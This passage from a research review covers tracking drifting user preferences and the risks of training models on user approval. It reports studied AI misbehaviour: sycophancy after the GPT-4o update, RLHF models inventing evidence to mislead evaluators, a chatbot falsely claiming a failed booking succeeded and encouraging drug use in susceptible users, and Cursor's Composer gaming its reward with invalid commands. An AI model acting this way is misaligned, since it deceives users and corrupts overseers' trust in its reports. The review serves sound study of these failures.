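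After each rating, the system changes the weight $w_k$ on aspect $k$ in proportion to

$$w_k\,e^{\eta\,(f-b)\,z_k}$$

and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. Here $f$ is the rating, $b$ is a running average of the user's recent ratings, $z_k$ is the share of the summary devoted to aspect $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Subtracting the running average means that a generous rater and a harsh one have similar effects.

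Suppose a user has weights of 0.60 on fragrance, 0.30 on packaging and 0.10 on price. They see a summary that is 80% about fragrance and 10% about each of the other two, and rate it 0.3 below their average. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11. The weights on packaging and price both rise because the rating doesn't show which of them the user wanted to read about instead. To find out, the learner needs ratings of further summaries with a different mix.

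The system stores no old ratings, and their influence fades as new ratings change the weights. Roy and colleagues also keep every weight above a small minimum. Because updates multiply the weights, a weight that reached zero would stay there, and the system could not respond if the user became interested in that aspect again.

Their regret bound contains the same trade-off as the choice of a window. With a constant learning rate, its main terms have the form

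$$\frac{C_1+C_2V_T}{\eta}+C_3\,\eta\,T$$

where $V_T$ is the path length of the user's weights and the other letters are constants. A high learning rate reduces the cost of drift but makes the system react more to each noisy rating. The best rate depends on $V_T$, which nobody knows in advance. Roy and colleagues use a rate that falls over time, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1+ct}$ for a constant $c$. If $c$ is 1, the rate after 400 rounds is a twentieth of its initial value. This is a good choice if preferences settle down, but it makes the system slow to follow a change that comes late.

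In one simulation, a user's main interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The system's estimate followed with a delay if it chose sentences partly at random. A version that always chose the highest-scoring sentences recovered less well, because it showed few sentences about the new interest and so received little feedback on them. This problem doesn't arise when people correct an assistant in words, since they can mention something it never offered.

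Roy and colleagues also compared PREFER with other methods on simulated users whose preferences stayed the same. Its final average rating was 0.701, compared with 0.696 for Thompson sampling, an older bandit method, so the particular update rule seems to matter little. A small language model that chose the sentences itself scored 0.468 without past feedback and 0.474 with recent feedback in its prompt, so having the feedback available was apparently not enough for that model to use it.

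The study also included 61 human participants, who preferred PREFER's summaries to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. The researchers gave them a scenario and showed them summaries tailored to it. The result supports tailoring summaries in general, but these comparisons did not test whether the system can follow a real person's changing interests.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Windows, discounts and restarts discard old information about every preference, including those that haven't changed. For example, someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose an algorithm that increases its uncertainty estimates only where its recent predictions have been poor.

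The algorithm, also called PEARL, chooses among several candidate responses to a user's prompt. A small neural network predicts the user's rating $\mu$ of each candidate. The algorithm also keeps track of how much evidence it has about responses of each kind, and calculates an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each candidate. It then shows the candidate with the highest value of

$$\mu+c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma$$

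where $\varepsilon$ is a running average of its recent prediction errors for that user and $c$ is a constant. When its predictions are good, $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 and it shows the response with the highest predicted rating. When they are bad, it tries responses it knows less about.

The running average responds quickly, because the latest error makes up 70% of it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the next prediction is off by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.365, and the bonus for uncertain responses becomes seven times as large. If a careless click caused that error and the next error is only 0.05, $\varepsilon$ falls back to 0.14.

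In standard algorithms of this type, $\sigma$ can only shrink as evidence accumulates. PEARL increases it when an error is larger than the running average error for that user, but only for responses similar to the one it got wrong. The increase is proportional to the square of the error. With the default settings, if the algorithm has about 100 ratings of one kind of response, an error of 0.5 makes it about as uncertain about that kind as it was 20 ratings earlier.

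To test this, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, they reversed all the ratings of half the users, so that each user's favourite response became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses after ten passes through the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the best response would have scored 0.875.

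| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Model that never updates | 0.541 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Sliding window (best of three lengths) | 0.560 |
| Discount of 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Updating, but always showing the top prediction | 0.601 |
| Discount of 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Restarts (best of three thresholds) | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |

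When 75% of users reversed their ratings, the model that never updated scored 0.480, below random choice at 0.537. With no reversals, PEARL scored 0.681 and always showing the top prediction scored 0.684, so the ability to adapt barely lowered the score.

The sliding windows probably did badly because the data are so sparse. The windows covered between 200 and 1,000 interactions across 1,500 users, so even the longest held less than one rating per user on average. A separate window for each user would be a fairer comparison in a service where people return often.

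Several details make PEARL's lead less impressive. The algorithm is meant for people who change some preferences and keep others, such as someone who changes their mind about length but not accuracy. In the test, however, half of the users reversed all their preferences and the rest changed none. The test also ran the algorithm through the same interactions ten times, which would not happen in real use. After one pass, PEARL had no reliable lead over always showing the top prediction when half the users reversed their ratings, and it was 1.3 points behind when a quarter did.

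In another test, 75% of users changed their preferences gradually over three passes and then stopped. PEARL finished at 0.641, compared with 0.605 for always showing the top prediction. Without restored uncertainty, it still reached 0.639, so selective forgetting contributed little. Nearly all of the gain came from exploring more for users whose ratings PEARL predicted badly.

### What each method must know in advance

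None of these methods works without assumptions about how preferences move or how people will reveal it.

| Method | What it needs from people | What the developer must choose or know |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Dated labels | How long labels stay useful |
| NS-DPO | Dated comparisons | A discount; for the guarantee, a limit on total drift |
| PREFER | A rating of each summary | The number of aspects and the learning rate |
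| PEARL | A rating of each chosen response | How strongly to react to prediction errors |
| PAHF | Answers to questions and explicit corrections | When notes are similar enough to merge |

A developer with dated labels can test how much to discount older ones. They set aside the latest month of comparisons, train on the earlier ones with several discounts, and keep the discount that predicts the latest month best. This requires several training runs, and it finds the discount that suited the most recent drift. If preferences were stable for two years and changed yesterday, the test will lead the developer to weight all labels equally.

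PEARL and PAHF work without information about when or how fast preferences will change, because they react to mistakes. But mistakes also have other causes. PEARL treats a careless rating like a changed preference, and PAHF may overwrite a correct note because its user misspoke. Asking the user to confirm before replacing an old note would catch some of these errors, but the user would have to answer another question.

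Preferences that change with mood are harder to track. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt through stored experience, points out that old evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return. If someone prefers short answers at work and long ones at home, a model that heavily discounts old evidence has to relearn both preferences every day. PAHF can handle this if the user states the condition, as Kate did by saying she wanted tea when sleepy. If she had only said "I'd like tea", the assistant might have replaced its note about Coke and been wrong the next morning.

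The standard theory of drifting bandits also assumes that preferences change independently of the learner. Lee and Oh explicitly assume, for their guarantees, that these changes do not depend on the random variation in the rewards the learner receives. The simulations for NS-DPO, PAHF, PREFER and PEARL likewise changed users' preferences according to a plan that did not depend on what the system had shown them.

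## What happens when a model is trained on its users' approval?

A system can sway real users by what it tells them, an effect that the tests of PAHF, PREFER and PEARL left out. A chatbot that learns from users' approval can improve its score by giving better answers or by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters its users or agrees with them too readily.

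### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the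 pre-release tests measured. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. It believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

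Changes that are harmless individually could add up in this way. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If thumbs-ups have half the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.70. It still scores higher at 55%, but at 60% the flattering reply leads by 0.72 to 0.70. Two changes that each raise the weight by five percentage points would therefore pass when tested separately but reverse the ranking when combined.

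The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the model had just been trained to improve. A model that has become better at pleasing people should do well on such a test even if its advice has not improved.

### Do people rate agreeable answers higher?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to be sycophantic, and it endorsed people's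 actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. But it also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. On a 7-point scale, these two effects were about 1 point and about half a point in the live conversations, and 2.0 and 1.5 points in the first experiment.

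No outsider judged who was right in the participants' conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did. Still, sycophantic replies that made people less willing to apologise got better ratings, and a developer would train on those ratings.

The preference for the sycophantic chatbot is slight. In the live experiment, its average quality rating was 0.46 points higher, and the reported margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other about 59% of the time. Training can turn this slight preference into a consistent habit. A reward model that learns the 59-41 split scores the agreeable reply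 only a little higher, but maximising that score favours agreeing in every such conversation, unless other rewards or the penalty for moving away from the original model outweigh the difference.

### Wrong answers that look right

Disputes between friends rarely have a known correct answer, so it is hard to measure how far approval departs from quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks where correctness can be checked. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

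The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Correct decisions earned more money. Each group judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on judgements of the same kind of argument, made without a time limit, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

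| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward model, people's judgements were wrong 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than random guessing.

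Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After RLHF, they were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer and cited the model's invented statistics as the reason. The model's faulty programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but they could still pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

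Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. When the researchers also trained models with the true answers as the reward, those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the original reward, which scored wrong answers that looked correct as highly as correct ones.

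The models had only 7 billion parameters, and people with more time would probably have caught more errors. But many users spend less than three minutes checking an answer before pressing thumbs-up.

### Singling out susceptible users

A chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users can reveal their beliefs, problems and weaknesses in conversation.

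In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model might do with that information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained model, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, the new model talked to more simulated users and learned from their ratings.

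In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to give such replies.

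Most real users would object to such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second test with a mix of users. They described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful replies. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

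If the model had to give everyone the same reply, the other 98% would have protected the susceptible users, because encouraging drug use would have lost far more thumbs-ups than it gained. But a model that can use the conversation to tell the groups apart gets the most approval by treating them differently. The size of the susceptible group then affects how quickly the model learns, but not which reply gets the most approval from that group.

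Safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

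The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training on such users can do, but not how common such users are in reality. Williams and colleagues note that experimenting on real users would have raised ethical problems.

### What Meta gained by training on hearts

User feedback has these risks, but it is cheap, and it spares companies from relying on paid annotators, whose guidelines may not match what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that users attach to its messages.

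Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million examples in which they raised the share of hearted messages to 10%. They tested the model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the number of hearts in A/B tests.

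They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

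In absolute terms, the largest gain was 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The evidence for the smaller gain is weak. Its p-value is 0.034, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also said goodbye more often, because users often give a heart to end a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

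The safety score also fell, and users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The 16% drop in the helpfulness score is hard to reconcile with the statement in Han and colleagues' introduction that the chatbot remained helpful and safe while making its gains.

Hearts are somewhat linked to lasting satisfaction. New users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. But this does not show that earning more hearts would keep people coming back, because people who already like a product may both give more hearts and keep using it.

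### Accepted code

Programmers give a different kind of feedback when they accept or ignore a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company Cursor uses this to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

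$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor releases an updated model, collects reactions to it and has the data ready for the next update within two hours. This keeps the feedback relevant to what the current model does.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 20 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 20 out of 79. The benefit was fewer interruptions, which Jain presents as the aim because wrong suggestions are distracting.

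In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor then started counting such commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Tab's reward similarly discourages doubtful suggestions, which is useful because a programmer can easily do without them, but someone who has asked an agent to fix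 a bug needs the edit. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

### Learning from complaints

Chatbot users seldom press a feedback button, but they often complain in their messages. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' reactions. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in about 5%.

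The DRIFT method turns each complaint into a training pair for DPO. The reply the user disliked becomes the rejected response. The model reads the whole conversation, including the complaint, and writes a new reply, which becomes the preferred response. In the next round, the improved model writes the preferred responses.

After two rounds of DRIFT training on all the complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Much of the AlpacaEval gain came from the brief initial training that all the methods shared, which used 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user later became satisfied. This alone raised the win rate to 42.7%. After a correction for answer length, DRIFT's win rate was 42.7%, compared with 42.1% after the initial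 training.

A method called SPIN, which used replies that had satisfied users as the preferred responses, made the same model worse. The model's WildBench score fell to 37.9 and its win rate to 20.6%. SPIN trained the model to imitate a fixed set of old ChatGPT replies, which may have been worse than what the model could already write, so these results don't prove that complaints are better evidence than praise.

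A complaint often includes what went wrong, like the corrections that PAHF learns from. A user who writes "I asked for a table" is stating a fact about the request and can see at once that the table is missing. But "You're wrong, I did nothing bad" is also a complaint, and training on it would teach the model to give in, which neither test was designed to detect.

### Asking for the rating later

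When people can't yet judge an answer, developers can ask for a rating later. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this delay by showing evaluators a plausible outcome of the chatbot's advice before asking for a rating.

They tested it mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three models have it. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world (here, what the televisions can do), and $U$ how well the purchase turns out. An immediate rating reflects

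$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U]$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes about the televisions. The chatbot can raise this by changing the belief. A rating with hindsight reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U]$$

where $P$ comes from a model of the world that does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely claims that one does, the customer buys it and expects a good result, worth 1, but gets a useless television, worth −1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing, worth 0. The customer therefore rates the lie higher immediately but honesty higher in hindsight. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly gives the television 8K resolution 20% of the time, the lie is still worth only $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average, less than the 0 from honesty.

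Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the customers, simulate the outcomes and choose the better of two conversations, which gave 10,000 training comparisons. When they trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, trained identically except that one used immediate judgements and the other used judgements made with hindsight. People rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs.

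| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better.

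The purchases were imaginary, and the outcome of each depended on a single fact that the simulation could supply. Advice about a quarrel or a career can have many consequences over months or years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would require more elaborate simulations.

### How soon can users tell?

User feedback worked best where people could quickly see whether the output was good. A programmer knows almost at once whether a suggested line is the one they were about to type. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, by which time the user may have run the code. By contrast, the customer with the failed booking doesn't discover the problem until they get to the airport, and someone who decides not to apologise to a friend may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

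Only the shopping experiment compared early and late judgements with everything else held equal. The other studies differ in their tasks, models and users, and Cursor has a commercial interest in reporting success, so the pattern across them is weaker evidence than the shopping result.

Quick feedback is also reliable only about what people can see at the time. Meta's users could tell at once whether a message was warm, and training on their heart reactions made the messages warmer. But users may accept a line of code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, and training a model on acceptance does not discourage such flaws.

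Waiting for better evidence has drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work alone for hours, which will make feedback rarer, although each judgement will cover a finished result. Very long delays make it hard to tell which reply led to the outcome. Han and colleagues warn that whether users come back is much harder to predict from a chatbot's messages than hearts are. If half of users normally return, a company needs about 39,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change, and even then it won't know which messages caused it.

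Developers can also limit the influence of quick approval. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. In the earlier example with a frank and a flattering reply, a minimum of 0.8 on the main reward would rule out the flattering one however many thumbs-ups it received. They have not tested this, and it would work only if the main reward gives flattering replies low scores, which it may not if it is based on ratings from people who also like being flattered.

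## Which preferences should count if the system can change them?

A system trained on people's choices can raise its score by giving them more of what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. The methods for following drifting preferences can't distinguish between the two. If a music app's recommendations lead its listeners to prefer jazz, a model that gives recent choices more weight will recommend even more jazz.

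### When predictions change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions affect the outcome. One of their examples is a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution $D(w)$ depends on the model's parameters $w$, and the quantity to make small is the performative risk, the average loss on the data that appear once the model is in use:

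$$\mathrm{PR}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(w)}\big[\ell(z;w)\big]$$

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. If they keep doing so, the model may reach a stable point, where it is the best fit to the data it produces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. But another model may have a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same calculation fits a music app. Suppose the app predicts that a listener will choose jazz over pop with probability $0.5+w$. Without the app's influence, the listener would choose jazz 60% of the time. But the app displays jazz more prominently when it predicts jazz, which raises the actual probability to $0.6+0.3w$.

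The first model predicts 60%, and the listener then chooses jazz 63% of the time. A retrained model predicts 63%, which raises the actual rate to 63.9%. Repeated retraining converges where the prediction matches the actual rate, at $w=0.1/(1-0.3)$, or about 0.14. With squared loss, however, the performative risk is $0.25-0.2w+0.4w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0.1/(1-0.6)=0.25$.

| Model | Predicted share of jazz | Actual share of jazz | Average loss |
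|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable point | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest performative risk | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The last model's prediction is 7.5 points too high, yet its loss is the lowest, because it has made the listener more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and curved enough. Otherwise it may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a high chance of a jam and crowd onto it when the app forecasts a low chance. Each retrained model then makes the opposite prediction from the one before, and each is wrong. The best the app can do is forecast a 50% chance.

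A stable model can still be a poor predictor. Suppose listeners followed the music app, so that a prediction of 50% led to jazz half the time and a prediction of 100% led to jazz every time. Both predictions would be accurate, but the first would have the highest possible performative risk and the second would have none. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can be well calibrated on the data it produces and still have the highest performative risk.

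None of these quantities depends on whether the listener wanted to hear more jazz. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes researchers in this field for treating the influence of predictions as a technical problem, and argues for continuous involvement by institutions instead of a search for an equilibrium. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which rules out a listener whose tastes have changed after a year with the app.

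### A reward function that the system can alter

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such lasting changes. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a learner's actions move it from one situation to another and earn rewards. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

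- a set of situations $s$;
- a set of preference states $\theta$, which cover anything in a person's mind that affects their judgements, including beliefs and moods;
- a set of actions $a$;
- the probability of each next situation and next preference state, given the current ones and the action;
- a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each preference state.

The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the situation. Since each preference state has its own reward function, the model can represent how someone judges an action today, even if they would welcome that action after being manipulated.

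In the paper's main example, an AI system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original preferences. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

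Suppose the system runs for ten days and Bob starts with his original preferences. Its total reward depends on which Bob does the scoring.

| Preferences used for scoring | Do nothing every day | Show conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he has each day | 100 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises the reward Bob gives each day will convert him, because it loses 100 on the first day but gains 100 on each of the other nine.

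This looks like clear manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired. But exercise gives her energy, and then she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she's tired. Many people would think the trainer should nudge her, although others would find this paternalistic. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

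### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences count.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Reward at each moment, by the preferences held then | Rewards shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Reward over the whole period, by the preferences held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
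| Initial reward | Reward over the whole period, by the preferences held at the start | Can freeze those preferences, and can still encourage influence |
| Natural shifts | Reward by the preferences people would have had without the system | Can still encourage influence, and gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but without altering how preferences develop | May allow little except inaction |
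| Myopic reward | Only the immediate reward | Still rewards influence that works at once |
| Privileged reward | Reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as inaction by every preference state the person could reach | May allow nothing except inaction |

Existing methods resemble some of these under simplifying assumptions. TAMER and recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks are close to real-time reward. RLHF for chatbots is close to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Fitting a reward model once and then training a chatbot on it for long conversations is close to initial reward.

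Using initial preferences can trap people in the preferences they started with, even though it seems a safe way to remove the system's incentive to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Refitting the reward model may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same.

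Serving initial preferences can also change people in ways they come to regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, at a real-time reward of −10 per step. The natural-shifts objective fails in the same way. It uses the preferences Derek would have had without the system, and because he would never have tried poetry, those preferences still favour it.

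Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts influence only if no version of the person would be worse off than if the system did nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it selects one that no other plan improves on for every version. For Bob, a single day of conspiracy theories lowers the total as scored by his original preferences, so only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this result that robustness makes alignment trivial unless designers also have a way to judge preference changes.

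Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that every objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also rated the behaviour each objective produces in five examples. Constrained real-time reward was acceptable or roughly acceptable in all five, because doing nothing was never disastrous. Its drawbacks would be clearer for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

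#### Objections to the examples

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's real-time reward scores are right, they show he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if satisfaction can be added up across time and scores can be compared between two different versions of him. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob also can't fix the problem by giving conspiracy theories a much lower score at the start. If his original self can assign −10,000 to protect himself, his converted self can answer with +10,000, and each can keep choosing more extreme scores.

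Another suggestion is to use a single reward function that takes the preference state as an input. That changes the notation, but designers still have to decide how much the preferences of each moment should count. Learning preferences perfectly wouldn't settle this either, since the examples already give the system every version of Bob's preferences and the effects of its actions on them.

### How far ahead the system looks

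The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which a system tries to maximise its reward. Converting Bob earns 110 less than inaction on the first day and 90 more on each later day. Over two days, converting him earns 0 and inaction earns 20, so a system with real-time reward leaves him alone. Over three days, converting him earns 100 and inaction earns 30, so the system converts him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two preference states, where the change is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward after the change than it could before, influence becomes the best plan once the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon also allows more kinds of influence, since some take many steps.

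A shorter horizon can also cause problems. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Looking further ahead can discourage this, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward, and converting Bob never lowers it because he enjoys the result.

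### Do AI systems change what people want?

Several recent experiments show that AI systems can persuade people on a particular topic. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked to chatbots instructed to argue for a political position. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour too.

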